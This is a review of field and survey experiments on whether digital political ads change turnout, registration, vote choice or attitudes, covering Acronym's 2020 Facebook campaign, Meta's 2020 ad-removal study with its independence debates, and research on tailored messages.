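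An extra voter among the Biden leaners is not necessarily an extra vote for Biden. Suppose a score of 35 means a 35 per cent chance of supporting Trump, and the voters gained or lost split in the same way as the rest of their group. The 2,100 extra voters would then add about 600 votes to Biden's margin, and the 1,500 missing Trump leaners would add about 450 more. Targeting the whole sample at Acronym's prices would have cost over $5 million, or about $5,000 for each vote added to the margin. The campaign was therefore a very expensive way to change who turns out, though any persuasion would lower the cost per vote, possibly by a lot.

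Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that Russia's Facebook ads in 2016 are unlikely to have changed turnout enough to decide that election, since they cost about $150,000 and Acronym spent about 60 times as much. Acronym's result also makes it harder to accept the estimate by Kim and colleagues that voter-suppression ads in 2016 lowered turnout by 1.86 points among those who saw them. The confidence interval for Trump leaners in 2020 excludes a fall of more than about 0.8 points, or about 1.4 points if the ads affected only the 60 per cent whom Facebook matched. However, Acronym ran attack ads and news stories, not calls to boycott the election or false information about how to vote, which might lower turnout more.

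### The small-dose objection

Before 2020, campaign professionals could dismiss most experiments of this kind as too small. The pollster Mark Mellman compared them to giving one group a single potato chip and another group none, then testing whether the chip affected their health. Voters see many political messages, so adding one or two may do nothing even if a whole campaign has a large effect.

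Acronym's experiment delivered an average of 754 impressions per voter over eight months, which few real campaigns could exceed. That figure is less impressive as a measure of attention, because only about 1 per cent of the promoted news ads on Facebook led to a click, and 53 per cent of the videos played for at least two seconds while at least half visible. Real campaigns face the same indifference, so the low engagement does not make the test unrealistic.

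The other part of the objection is that the control group saw plenty of political advertising from other sources. Acronym accounted for only about 1 per cent of the Facebook spending on ads that named Biden or Trump and targeted at least one of its states. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding one large campaign to an election already full of them, not the combined effect of all the ads. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election*, came closer to measuring the combined effect by removing political ads from some users' feeds.

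The researchers think the treatment group still received far more anti-Trump advertising than the control group. Most ads on Facebook are commercial, so when Acronym did not bid for a user, the slot would usually have gone to a commercial advertiser. Most other campaigns also spent their money in the final weeks and targeted educated, frequent voters, whereas Acronym started early and targeted people who paid little attention to politics. These arguments are reasonable, but nobody recorded which ads the control group saw.

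The 754 impressions are an average, and Facebook may not have spread them evenly. The 2019 audit by Ali and colleagues found that Facebook's system delivered ads more cheaply to people who already agreed with them. If it did the same here, Biden leaners would have received more of Acronym's ads than Trump leaners did. The smaller effect on Trump leaners could then reflect fewer ads as well as a weaker response to them.

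### Ads and vote choice in Florida

An earlier experiment measured votes, but showed people far less advertising. For *Does digital advertising affect vote choice?*, Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) worked with a Democratic-leaning political action committee, a group that raises and spends money on elections, before the 2018 congressional elections in Florida. Election results are not published for any area smaller than a precinct, so the researchers randomised areas instead of people. They assigned 106 ZIP codes in four congressional districts to one of two video ads, and 104 to no ads.

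Both videos attacked Republicans over gun control. One showed teachers carrying handguns in class, and the other showed a pupil texting his mother while a gunman was loose in the school. The ads started 12 days before the election, cost $60,000 and drew more than 1.1 million views of at least three seconds. About ten viewers skipped the ad for every one who watched to the end.

The researchers then compared the Democrats' share of the two-party vote in 853 precincts that each lay within a single ZIP code. After adjusting for earlier elections, they estimated an effect of −0.04 points, with a standard error of 0.85. *Errata On Coppock, Green and Porter (2022)* gives the estimate without that adjustment as +0.2 points, with a standard error of 2.2, correcting the article's figures of 2.1 and 3.0. Past results predict a precinct's vote very well, so adjusting for them removes most of the noise.

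Even the adjusted estimate is compatible with effects ranging from a loss of about 1.7 points to a gain of about 1.6, and an effect at either end would be large enough to decide many close races. If the true effect had been 1 point, an experiment of this size would have detected it only 21 per cent of the time.

To get a more precise estimate, Coppock and colleagues combined their result with those of three earlier field experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Two of these experiments, both American, used surveys to measure whom people supported. The third randomised ads for Germany's Christian Democrats by area and used real election results. The four estimates were 1.6, 1.1, 0.9 and −0.04 points, none of them statistically significant alone. Their weighted average is 0.7 points, with a standard error of about 0.4. The researchers describe this as a "relatively sharp picture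 of small positive effects". That is too generous, because the confidence interval for the average still includes zero and more than half of the weight comes from the German study.

Coppock and colleagues calculate in their preprint that if the ads had moved the result by 0.7 points, the Florida group would have paid only $8.68 per vote, including the cost of making the videos. But the ads received about 1.4 short views for each of the 822,783 voters in the targeted areas. So little exposure probably did not move the result by 0.7 points, and the group's own experiment found no sign of such an effect. The potato-chip objection applies to the Florida test, so its null result is weak evidence about what an intensive campaign could do to vote choice.

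Inattention may not fully explain results like this. *No Better Than Soup?* (Barrett and McGregor, 2025) tested real Facebook ads from the 2020 Biden and Trump campaigns in an online survey, with an ad for a can of soup as the control. Ads meant to persuade, raise money or collect supporters' contact details had no detectable overall effect on any measured outcome.

### Voter registration in the UK

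Registering to vote should be easier to influence than voting. In the UK it takes about five minutes online, and an ad can link straight to the form. Unan, John and colleagues (2024), in *Null effects of social media ads on voter registration*, ran three trials with ads on Instagram, Snapchat and Facebook, at a total cost of about £15,000.

| Election | Who or what the researchers randomised | Outcome | Estimated effect |
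|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 general election | 879 small postal areas | Registration among young people | −0.9 points |
| 2021 English local elections | 1,981 small postal areas | Registration with a postal vote | −2.0 points |
| 2021 English local elections | 9,290 supporters of a housing group | Individual registration | +0.1 points |

None of these effects was significant. The ads in the first trial came from a civic organisation and featured social media influencers. The other two trials used messages based on behavioural research, such as reassurance that registering is quick. In the third trial, the researchers also checked turnout and found no effect.

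The first campaign received about two million impressions and 18,421 clicks, which an advertiser would normally count as a success. But registrations did not measurably rise, so clicks seem to be a poor guide to whether political ads work. Some of the people who clicked may already have been registered, or may have been going to register anyway.

These are weaker null results than Acronym's. According to the preprint by Unan and colleagues, the trials rule out increases of more than 2.3 points, but not a rise of 1 point, which would have been a bargain for £8,000. The researchers had usable registration data for only 686 of the 879 areas in the first trial and 731 of the 1,981 in the second. Data were missing about equally often in areas with and without ads, so the gaps probably did not bias the results, but they made them less precise.

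### When ads seemed to raise turnout

The most encouraging results for advertisers come from two experiments in Texas, and in both the effect appeared only where the election was competitive. For *The Conditional Effects of Microtargeted Facebook Advertisements on Voter Turnout*, Haenschen (2022) worked with Progress Texas, a progressive organisation, before the 2018 congressional elections. From a list of 871,479 voters aged 40 or under who rarely voted, she randomly chose four groups of 40,000. Each group received seven weeks of Facebook ads on a different issue: abortion rights, healthcare, immigration or gun control. The remaining voters were the control group.

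Overall, the ads had no detectable effect on turnout (−0.04 percentage points). The abortion-rights ads raised turnout the most, by 0.49 points, but this was not significant after Haenschen corrected for the number of comparisons. In competitive congressional districts, the same ads raised turnout by 1.66 points, which remained significant after the correction. The other three sets of ads had no effect there.

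Haenschen had planned to compare competitive districts with safe ones, so this result did not come from searching every possible subgroup. But it is the strongest of eight combinations of issue and district type, and the strongest of several results usually exaggerates the true effect. It also rests on only about 6,200 people assigned the abortion-rights ads in those districts. In an unplanned analysis, she reports that the effect was concentrated among women, but the estimates of 1.86 points for women and 1.42 for everyone else are too close to support that claim.

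A typical ad reached only about 35 per cent of the people assigned to it. Haenschen divides 1.66 by 0.35 and estimates that the ads raised turnout by almost 5 points among those who received them, about as much as a visit from a canvasser. Her likely range of 3.8 to 5.3 points is far too narrow, because with so few people in the group, chance alone makes anything from about 1 to 8 points plausible. She also warns that Facebook probably showed the ads to the people most receptive to them, so paying to reach the other 65 per cent might achieve much less.

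Journalist's Resource's *Targeted internet ads may improve millennial voter turnout* describes the second experiment, which used ads on ordinary websites rather than social media. Haenschen and Jay Jennings worked with the Dallas Morning News before the city's 2017 elections. They randomly assigned 74,102 voters aged 23 to 35 to see ads for the newspaper's election coverage, reminders to vote, both or neither. In competitive districts, turnout was 0.52 percentage points higher among those assigned both kinds of ad than in the control group. Fewer than 2 per cent of these voters had voted in either of the previous two city elections, so even half a point was a noticeable change.

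A competitive race is not enough for digital ads to raise turnout, because all of Acronym's ads ran in battleground states and average turnout did not change. The Dallas ads were about the election itself, and the last few ads in the Texas campaign urged people to vote, while the Acronym ads tested here were about Trump and Biden. A reminder can also have more effect in a local election than in a presidential one, which few people overlook. Acronym ran a separate programme in 2020 to get left-leaning voters to the polls, with its own randomly chosen control group, which might have helped explain why the results differed. The researchers decided not to analyse it, partly because it was smaller and partly because Acronym had lost the full list of people it had treated.

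## Removing political ads from Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US election

Acronym could randomise only its own ads, so its control group still saw other advertisers' political ads. Removing all political ads from a person's feed requires the platform's cooperation. Meta worked with one research team, Allcott and colleagues, to remove them from thousands of users' feeds for the last six weeks of the same election campaign and study the effects.

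The team also surveyed the users about their politics and had Meta's records of the ads those users received. These data show to what extent each party's ads reached its own supporters, which the age and gender figures in Meta's public archive cannot.

### Who saw which ads

In the control group, whose feeds Meta did not change, the average Facebook user saw 23 political ads a week, counting repeats. Allcott and colleagues compare this with an estimate that the average American saw 8.4 political ads a week on television before the presidential elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012. Heavy users raised the Facebook average. The median was about 9 a week, one user in five averaged less than one, and the top 1 per cent saw at least 175. Over the six weeks, the average Facebook user saw 72 different ads a total of 132 times. On Instagram, the average was 6.2 ads a week and the median was 1.8.

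People in swing states and people who had voted in 2016 saw more political ads than others, while independents and undecided voters saw fewer.

The researchers used two definitions of a presidential ad to find out whose ads people saw. The narrow definition, from OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, covers ads from sponsors with financial ties to the presidential campaigns. These ads made up 20 per cent of political ad impressions. The broad definition, from the Wesleyan Media Project, which studies campaign advertising, adds other ads about the race, bringing the share to 61 per cent. The table groups independents who lean towards a party with that party's supporters.

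| Facebook control group | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Political ad impressions per user over six weeks | 139 | 133 |
| Presidential ads favouring the user's own party (narrow definition) | 93% | 83% |
| Presidential ads favouring the user's own party (broad definition) | 92% | 66% |

Under the broad definition, a third of the presidential ads that Republicans saw favoured the Democrats, partly because Democratic ads made up 67 per cent of the partisan total. Some ads may also have been assigned to the wrong side, because software was used to classify many sponsors and was wrong about 12 per cent of the time in a test. Even so, these figures imply that 80 to 90 per cent of each side's presidential ads that reached partisans went to its own supporters. If the ads had reached partisans at random, the figures would have been 60 per cent for Democratic ads and 40 per cent for Republican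 ones.

Advertisers' choices probably explain much of this. List-targeted ads accounted for 62 per cent of political impressions on Facebook and 71 per cent on Instagram. Among presidential ads on Facebook, the share was 73 per cent under the broad definition and 90 per cent under the narrow one. Allcott and colleagues suggest that campaigns may have deliberately targeted their own supporters.

But advertisers also use lists to exclude people. A campaign might, for instance, exclude those who have already donated. According to the supplement by Allcott and colleagues, ads that used an uploaded list to exclude people accounted for 78 per cent of presidential impressions under the narrow definition, while ads that used one to include people accounted for 35 per cent, with some ads doing both. The high share of list-targeted ads therefore doesn't mean that most ads went to people on a list of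 supporters.

Meta's delivery system may have added to the split, since the 2019 audit found that Facebook divided audiences by party even when the targeting was identical. The 2020 figures cover only the people who received the ads, not everyone the advertisers targeted, so they cannot be used to tell how much of the split came from targeting and how much from delivery.

Audiences split much less by gender than by party. Among all adult Facebook users in the US, 74 per cent of political ads, weighted by impressions, had audiences that were 40 to 60 per cent male. About 15 per cent went almost entirely to one gender. This supports the earlier point about the European studies, that a modest gender skew can coexist with a very large partisan one.

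### What the ads were for

Under the broad definition, 46 per cent of presidential ad impressions on Facebook sought donations, 17 per cent sought contact details or other information, 5.5 per cent sold merchandise, and only 26 per cent tried to persuade. The ads people saw from their own party mostly asked for money, while those from the other party most often tried to persuade.

This makes the partisan split seem less worrying, because a campaign has little reason to ask its opponent's supporters for money. It is also a reason to expect small effects on attitudes, since most of the ads weren't meant to change anyone's mind.

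Allcott and colleagues also conclude that few of the ads were meant to mobilise voters, but the data on this are weaker. The software sorted the ads into five categories (donation, merchandise, information, persuasion and other), none of which was for getting people to vote. An ad with that purpose could have been classified as persuasion or "other".

### How the experiment worked

Meta invited 14.6 million Facebook users and 4.6 million Instagram users to join a study about the election. About 75,000 Facebook users and 48,000 Instagram users completed the main survey in September 2020, and Meta then randomly assigned them to this experiment or to others running at the same time.

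On Facebook, Meta removed all political ads from the feeds of 8,736 people and only the list-targeted ones from the feeds of 8,708. The control group had 19,462 people, for a total Facebook sample of 36,906. On Instagram, the only treatment was removing all political ads, which Meta did for 10,716 people. The control group had 15,209, for a total Instagram sample of 25,925.

The removal lasted from 24 September to 3 November, election day. Whenever the system would have shown a removed ad, it showed the next eligible ad instead, so people saw as many ads as before. The replacement was always non-political in the groups that lost all political ads, but it could be political in the group that lost only list-targeted ads. That group still saw about 10 political ads a week, but its exposure to presidential ads under the narrow definition fell from 4.7 a week to 0.55.

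In the consent form, the researchers warned participants that they might see more or fewer ads about retail, entertainment or politics, and listed several other possible changes to their feeds, but did not tell anyone which change they would get. This reduces the risk that participants gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, questioned the participants again between 4 and 18 November, and just over 70 per cent responded. It also looked for the participants in state voter files and donation records, but only 48 per cent of them had a voter-file match certain enough to use.

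The researchers estimated each effect with a regression, which in simplified form is:

outcome = τ × (ads removed) + earlier answers and traits + randomisation group + error

Here τ is the average treatment effect of removing the ads. The Facebook groups differed slightly by chance at the start. For example, 81.2 per cent of the control group had voted in 2016, compared with 80.1 per cent of each treatment group, and the treatment groups had more people on low incomes. Adjusting for earlier answers and traits should correct most of this. The Instagram groups were well balanced.

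The researchers registered their analysis plan on 23 September 2020, the day before the removal began. Their manuscript says they updated the plan on 8 May 2023, the day before the final survey started, but that survey started in November 2020, so at least one of these details is wrong. If they did update the plan in 2023, they could have seen results first.

### Effects on knowledge, polarisation and trust

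The researchers chose nine main outcomes. The knowledge measure tested what people knew about the candidates' policies and recent news, and whether they could tell true claims from false ones circulating at the time. Affective polarisation measured how much more favourably people viewed their own party than the other one, combining their feelings about each party's supporters, their feelings about its candidates, and how intelligent they thought its supporters were. Issue polarisation measured how closely people's views on eight issues, such as immigration and policing, matched their party's average.

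Perceived legitimacy measured agreement with six statements about American democracy, including that elections are free from fraud and from foreign influence. Participation counted activities such as attending a protest, giving money or trying to convince someone how to vote. Engagement measured clicks, comments and similar actions on political content other than ads. Trump favourability combined his approval rating with how much more warmly people felt about him than about Biden.

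The table gives the estimated effect of *removing* the ads, with the standard error in brackets. The first seven rows are in standard deviations, which measure how much people in the control group differed from one another. For comparison, college graduates scored 0.67 standard deviations higher on knowledge than other people.

| Outcome | Facebook, all political ads | Facebook, list-targeted ads | Instagram, all political ads |
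|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | −0.010 (0.021) | 0.000 (0.021) | −0.024 (0.017) |
| Affective polarisation | −0.002 (0.017) | 0.000 (0.017) | 0.004 (0.015) |
| Issue polarisation | 0.012 (0.012) | 0.016 (0.012) | 0.013 (0.011) |
| Perceived legitimacy | −0.013 (0.020) | −0.013 (0.019) | 0.009 (0.017) |
| Participation | −0.001 (0.016) | −0.023 (0.016) | 0.004 (0.016) |
| Engagement | 0.020 (0.008) | 0.015 (0.008) | 0.004 (0.010) |
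| Trump favourability | 0.002 (0.008) | 0.009 (0.008) | −0.009 (0.007) |
| Turnout, percentage points | −1.2 (0.7) | −0.6 (0.7) | −0.5 (0.6) |
| Trump's margin over Biden, percentage points | +0.5 (1.0) | +2.7 (1.0) | +0.8 (0.9) |

None of these effects is statistically significant once the researchers adjust for the number of outcomes they tested. The two that would be significant without the adjustment are the rise in engagement when Meta removed all political ads from Facebook and the rise in Trump's margin when it removed only the list-targeted ones.

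Oddly, people who saw no political ads interacted slightly more with other political content, especially posts by candidates. They may have spent a little more time on Facebook or looked for political content elsewhere on the site. The difference may also be due to chance.

### How small the polarising effect must be

Allcott and colleagues write that their confidence intervals rule out effects above 0.043 standard deviations on knowledge, both kinds of polarisation, legitimacy and participation. This limit applies only to positive effects, and some intervals extend further below zero, to about −0.057 for knowledge on Instagram.

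If political ads polarise people, removing them should reduce polarisation, so the lower end of the interval matters most here. For affective polarisation, it is about −0.035 on Facebook and −0.025 on Instagram. For issue polarisation, it is only about −0.01, because all three estimates show an increase. The experiment therefore suggests that six weeks of ads did little, if anything, to push people's policy views towards their party's.

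The researchers compare the 0.043 bound with an estimate that affective polarisation in the US has risen by an average of 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. The bound equals about two years of that rise, and the more relevant figure of 0.035 about 20 months. Over four decades the total rise would be nearly 0.9 standard deviations, so one campaign's ads on Facebook cannot have caused more than a small part of it.

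But at 0.021 a year, polarisation rises by only about 0.0024 in six weeks. Even if Facebook ads had caused that entire rise, the effect would have been a seventh of the standard error, and the experiment would almost certainly have missed it. Ads could therefore still have a small effect that builds up over many elections. The comparison with the long-run trend is also rough because the trend estimate comes from different surveys.

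In a summary for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, the researchers say they can rule out "even fairly small effects". This claim is fair for a sudden change in attitudes during the campaign, but less so for a slow one.

### Turnout and the units in the manuscript

In the manuscript, the researchers write that their confidence intervals exclude effects on turnout of more than "0.0069 percentage points". The correct figure is 0.69 percentage points, because they coded turnout as 1 for people who reported voting and 0 for those who did not. No survey of about 20,000 people could measure turnout precisely enough to support the smaller figure.

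The bound on the presidential vote has the same problem. The manuscript gives it as 0.027 percentage points, but the researchers coded a vote for Trump as 1, a vote for Biden as −1 and anything else as 0. A value of 0.027 is therefore a 2.7-point change in Trump's margin over Biden. If one person in a hundred switched from Biden to Trump, the margin would rise by 2 points.

Even after the correction, the turnout bound limits only how much removing ads could have raised turnout, as it would have if the ads had discouraged people from voting. If the ads had encouraged people to vote, removing them would have lowered turnout, and the interval for Facebook extends to a drop of about 2.6 points, which would be a very large effect for a few weeks of online ads. This part of the experiment is therefore good evidence that the ads did not keep many people from voting, but it cannot rule out that they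 raised turnout considerably.

Reported turnout fell by 1.2 points after removal, but voter files show a different pattern. Recorded turnout rose by 0.8 points in the two Facebook treatments combined (standard error 0.9) and fell by 0.2 points on Instagram (standard error 1.0). None of these results differs significantly from zero, and the disagreement between surveys and records suggests that the fall in reported turnout was mostly noise. Acronym's experiment measured turnout far more precisely, with a standard error of 0.12 points, but it tested only one organisation's ads.

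The researchers also studied the groups that ads might affect most. Among people expected to see many political ads, removal had no significant effect on any main outcome except engagement. The effects on undecided voters did not differ significantly from those on other people. Among Black and Hispanic Facebook users who were likely to see many political ads, removal raised reported turnout by 1.0 point, with a standard error of 1.6. This estimate is too imprecise to show whether the ads modestly discouraged voting.

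The 2020 figure is far below the 17.3-point gap that Kim and colleagues found in the most heavily targeted minority areas in 2016. Young Mie Kim worked on both studies. Both findings can be right because the 2016 study examined only voter-suppression ads, while Meta removed all kinds of political ads in 2020.

### Votes for each party's candidate

Trump's overall margin is a poor test of whether political ads win votes. Most Democrats and most Republicans saw mainly ads favouring their own party. If those ads made both groups more loyal, then without them Biden would lose some votes among Democrats and Trump would lose some among Republicans, and the margin might hardly change.

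Allcott and colleagues therefore also estimated the effect within each party. Seeing political ads on Facebook, compared with seeing none, increased the margin for a person's own party's candidate by an estimated 2.3 points among Democrats (standard error 1.3) and 1.3 points among Republicans (standard error 1.7). The combined estimate of 2.0 points (standard error 1.1) is just short of statistical significance, with a confidence interval from slightly below zero to about 4 points.

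This result gives the most support to the view that the ads worked, though it relies on people's own reports of how they voted. There is also no sign that more ads had more effect, since the estimate was still 2.0 points for people who were likely to see many political ads, who saw nearly twice as many as the average user. The evidence is compatible with no effect, and with an effect that would matter in a close state if only one party's ads disappeared.

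Since so many ads asked for money, donations should have been one of the easier outcomes to change. Donation records show no significant effect, but they cannot rule out that the ads raised up to $2.50 per person, and the survey cannot rule out up to $7.70. Few participants may have given through the ads, or those who did may have been people who would have given some other way without them. The records also miss some small gifts, the kind an ad in a feed is most likely to attract. Even $2.50 per person would have more than covered the cost of the ads, so a campaign could profit from an effect too small for this experiment to detect.

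### The isolated result on Trump's vote

Removing list-targeted ads from Facebook increased Trump's reported margin by 2.7 points (p = 0.007). But the researchers tested many outcomes, and when they adjusted for this, the p-value rose to 0.158, above their threshold of 0.05.

Most partisan presidential ads were Democratic, so removing them might be expected to hurt Biden. Most of the change did come from his side, with reported votes for Biden falling by 1.9 points and those for Trump rising by only 0.8.

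Allcott and colleagues nevertheless think the result is probably due to chance. Removing all political ads from Facebook, including the list-targeted ones, changed Trump's margin by only 0.5 points. A real effect should also have been larger among users who were likely to see many political ads, but when the researchers combined both Facebook treatments, Trump's margin fell by 0.3 points among those users and rose by 3.5 among users likely to see few. Removal also had no detectable effect on how people rated Trump, how they felt about Republicans, what they thought about the issues or how they voted in state-level races.

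The contrast between the two treatments is weaker evidence than it appears, because a gap of 2.2 points between groups of this size is just short of statistical significance. The pattern by ad exposure is more persuasive, because if ads change votes, removing three ads should not have a larger effect than removing thirty. One result like this is also unsurprising among so many tests, so it is not good evidence that list-targeting helped Biden.

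The experiment gives no other sign that list-targeted ads are especially powerful. But it compared people who saw the usual mix of political ads with people who saw fewer, so it didn't test the same message with and without targeting. List-targeted ads also differ from other political ads in content and purpose.

### What removing the ads could not test

Part of the concern about delivery skew is that people see too few ads from the other party. This experiment replaced political ads, mostly from people's own party, with commercial ones. To test the concern, an experiment would need to replace some of the same-party ads with ads from the other party. The results suggest that same-party ads did not polarise people much during the campaign. They don't show the effect of a balanced mix, which could plausibly reduce hostility, increase it or make no difference. Other experiments from the same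 partnership changed the posts in people's feeds, but not the partisan mix of the ads.

By the time the experiment began in late September, most of the campaign was over, many participants had seen months of political ads, and few were undecided. Both candidates were also very well known, which made persuasion hard to find. Allcott and colleagues accept that ads may have larger effects earlier in a campaign, or in elections where voters know less about the candidates.

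Meta removed political ads only from the platform on which a person had joined the study. Most Instagram participants (87 per cent) had a linked Facebook account, where political ads could still appear. Everyone could also see ads on television and political posts from friends. The results therefore concern the effect of political ads on one platform, on top of the other political content people could see.

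Another limit is that the experiment compared individuals, so even with a larger sample it could detect only effects on the people whose feeds changed. If a donation ad persuades one supporter to give $50 and the campaign spends the money on television, the television ad reaches treatment and control groups alike. Someone who sees an ad may also repeat its argument to a friend in either group. Banning political ads for everyone could therefore have effects that removing them for a few thousand people would not reveal.

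The participants were also unusual. Only about one in 200 of the Facebook users Meta invited completed the September survey. More than half of the Facebook sample had a college degree, and 55 per cent were Democrats or leaned Democratic. The researchers weighted the sample to match the platform's users on traits such as party, education and race, but weighting cannot correct for unmeasured traits, such as willingness to let researchers alter one's feed.

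### Meta's part in the research

The experiment was part of the U.S. 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study, in which Meta's staff worked with 17 outside academics. Meta funded the surveys and participant payments, made the changes to people's feeds and collected the platform data. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), Meta claimed that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout".

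Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the partnership from the inside without belonging to either team. Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* quotes him in the journal *Science* calling the studies rigorous and trustworthy but describing their independence as "independence by permission". He did not think the project should be a model for others. In a passage quoted by the University of Wisconsin–Madison, he wrote that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that affected the researchers' independence. Wagner was writing in 2023 about the partnership as a whole, before the ad study came out.

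The researchers answer such concerns by pointing to the rules they worked under. Natalie Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic team, chose its members, and Meta had no veto. Meta did not pay the academics for taking part. Named academics had the final say over each paper's analysis plan and text. Meta could review a paper before publication but could ask for changes only to protect confidential or personal information. Allcott and colleagues report that it asked for none in theirs. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram* goes further and calls the data access "no-strings-attached".

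Meta's employees wrote the code that turned raw platform data into usable tables. The academics reviewed the code and, where possible, reran the analyses on data without personal identifiers, but for some checks they looked at samples or totals on a shared screen. Meta also refused to release how many minutes people spent on its platforms, which it considered sensitive business information.

Two other episodes show how much the outside researchers depended on Meta. The team had planned to continue the experiment into December, but Meta unexpectedly stopped running political ads after the polls closed. The researchers also found that someone had attached the wrong ad details to the Instagram data. They could correct the details for only 13 per cent of participants, because the links to the other accounts had been cut to protect privacy. The finding that nearly all partisan ads on Instagram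 were Democratic therefore comes from people without a linked Facebook account, who may not be typical. The error did not affect the estimated effects of removing the ads.

Several of the academics also had earlier ties to Meta. The disclosures with the working-paper version of *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* show that Hunt Allcott had consulted on a matter related to the company, that Matthew Gentzkow had consulted for it, and that six other academics on the paper, including Stroud and Tucker, had received research funding from it. These ties do not contradict the statement that Meta paid nobody for this project, but they make "independent" a less exact description.

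The sharpest public dispute was over how Meta presented the partnership's first results, which concerned feeds rather than ads. Nick Clegg, then the company's president of global affairs, wrote that the results added to evidence that key features of Meta's platforms do not alone cause harmful polarisation. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Wagner and some of the researchers strongly disagreed with his account, and they and *Science* officials accused Meta of overstating or mischaracterising some findings. The researchers could therefore contradict Meta in public, but could not stop it from publicising its own interpretation.

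None of this is evidence that Meta altered the ad results, and the company had conflicting interests in what they showed. A finding that political ads do no harm is useful to Meta when it faces regulators, but because the company sells those ads, it would be less welcome to find that they have no detectable effect on votes or donations.

Wagner's objection is harder to answer when it concerns the choice of questions. Registering an analysis in advance stops a company from burying a result it dislikes, but it does not help with an experiment the company never agrees to run. Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023) reports that people involved in the project praised the access it gave them but warned against copying its terms. Researchers would need the same kind of access to replace some of each user's same-party ads with ads from the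 other side, or to repeat this experiment in a less familiar contest.

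## Whether messages tailored to the voter persuade more

When a campaign uploads a voter list, it chooses who may see its ad. Tailoring means choosing what each of those people sees, such as a video about wages for one voter and a video about crime for another. People use "microtargeting" for both, so they can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other. Meta's removal of list-targeted ads in 2020, for example, did not test tailoring.

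### When tailoring can help

Suppose a campaign for a higher minimum wage has two ads, and its audience is half Democrats and half Republicans. One ad argues that low-paid workers deserve fairer treatment, and the other that higher wages would cut welfare spending. Each ad raises support by the following number of percentage points:

| Ad shown | Democrats | Republicans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
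| Fairness ad to everyone | 5 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Welfare ad to everyone | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Fairness ad to Democrats, welfare ad to Republicans | 5 | 3 | 4.0 |

In general,

gain from tailoring = average of each group's best effect − best average effect of any single ad

Here the gain is 4.0 − 3.0 = 1.0 point, a third more than the best single ad achieves.

Tailoring helps here only because the two parties respond best to different ads. If the fairness ad moved Republicans by 3.5 points instead of 1, it would still work better on Democrats, but it would be the best ad for both parties. Showing it to everyone would then work as well as tailoring.

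The campaign also has to know which party each voter belongs to. If it misclassifies 20 per cent of each party's voters, the average effect falls to 3.5 points and tailoring loses half its advantage over showing everyone the fairness ad. If it misclassifies 40 per cent, tailoring does no better than that ad. Survey experiments mostly avoid this problem by asking participants about themselves, so they tend to show tailoring at its best.

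### Choosing among tested ads

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) measured this gain in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*. According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, in 2022 they surveyed more than 23,000 people online about either a universal basic income or the US Citizenship Act of 2021, an immigration bill. A control group received only basic information about the policy, while everyone else watched one of many video ads for it.

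The researchers used the results to train a machine-learning model to predict how well each ad would work on people with particular traits. They then ran a second round with over 5,000 participants. Some again saw no ad. The others saw an ad picked at random, the ad that had done best overall, or the ad that the model predicted would work best on someone like them. The second round matters because an ad can do best with a group in one test by luck, which is unlikely to happen again.

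Choosing the ad by a single trait, such as party, was about 70 per cent more persuasive than showing everyone the best single ad. Using up to four traits was no more persuasive than using one. One possible reason is that there was little more to gain, since adding age to party helps only if younger and older Democrats respond best to different ads. There may also have been too little data to find the best ad for each group. Four traits with three levels each make 81 combinations, so each combination has about 280 of the 23,000 people, who are then divided between two policies and many ads.

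The 70 per cent is also a relative gain. If the best single ad raises support by 1 point, tailoring raises it by 1.7.

The gain differed considerably between the two policies. By the formula above, tailoring can help a campaign only if its ads rank differently in different groups, and for one of the policies a single ad may have worked best on nearly everyone. Chance may also have contributed, because splitting the sample by policy makes each estimate less precise. The advantage was smaller still in another experiment, where the model chose which policy to raise with each person instead of which argument to use for a given policy.

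David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that tailoring is harder in politics than in commerce. Facebook can learn whether somebody bought a product and use that to improve its targeting, but a campaign rarely finds out whose mind it changed.

### How much the effects of ads vary

An earlier and larger study found little sign that different ads work better on different voters, which tailoring depends on. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 ads from the 2016 US presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks between March and election day, they randomly assigned people in a new sample to watch either campaign ads or a car insurance ad, then asked them about the candidates.

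On average, an ad moved opinion of the candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale in the intended direction. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Attack ads worked about as well as positive ones, and people in battleground states responded much like people elsewhere. Democrats, Republicans and independents did not clearly differ in how easily the ads moved them.

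Democrats were the one partial exception. Pro-Democratic ads shifted their voting intentions by 2.7 points in the intended direction (standard error 0.8), while pro-Republican ads seem to have backfired slightly, by 2.3 points (standard error 1.5). Republicans responded about equally to both. A campaign can't do much tailoring with this result, since Clinton would not have run ads for Trump. It may only mean that some ads work better on a party's own supporters, who are also the cheapest people to reach through Facebook's system.

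These results are compatible with a 70 per cent gain from tailoring. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck estimated that the true effects on voting intentions had a standard deviation of 2 points around the average of 0.7. An ad one standard deviation above average would therefore gain 2.7 points, nearly four times as much as a typical ad. That difference is small in absolute terms, and they could not rule out that all the ads worked equally well (p = 0.07). Their data are also too noisy to exclude a gain from tailoring, because raising an effect of 0.7 points by 70 per cent adds only 0.5 points, which is less than the standard error of their average.

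The study's title says that effects are small regardless of the receiver. They were small, but not entirely uniform. When the researchers split the results by viewers' party and by whether they lived in a battleground state, the effects on candidates' favourability varied by more than chance would explain (p = 0.0002), with an estimated standard deviation of 0.15 points, about three times the average effect. The same test found no such variation in the effects on voting intentions. The researchers did not measure personality or interest in politics, because they chose to run many short surveys instead of a few long ones.

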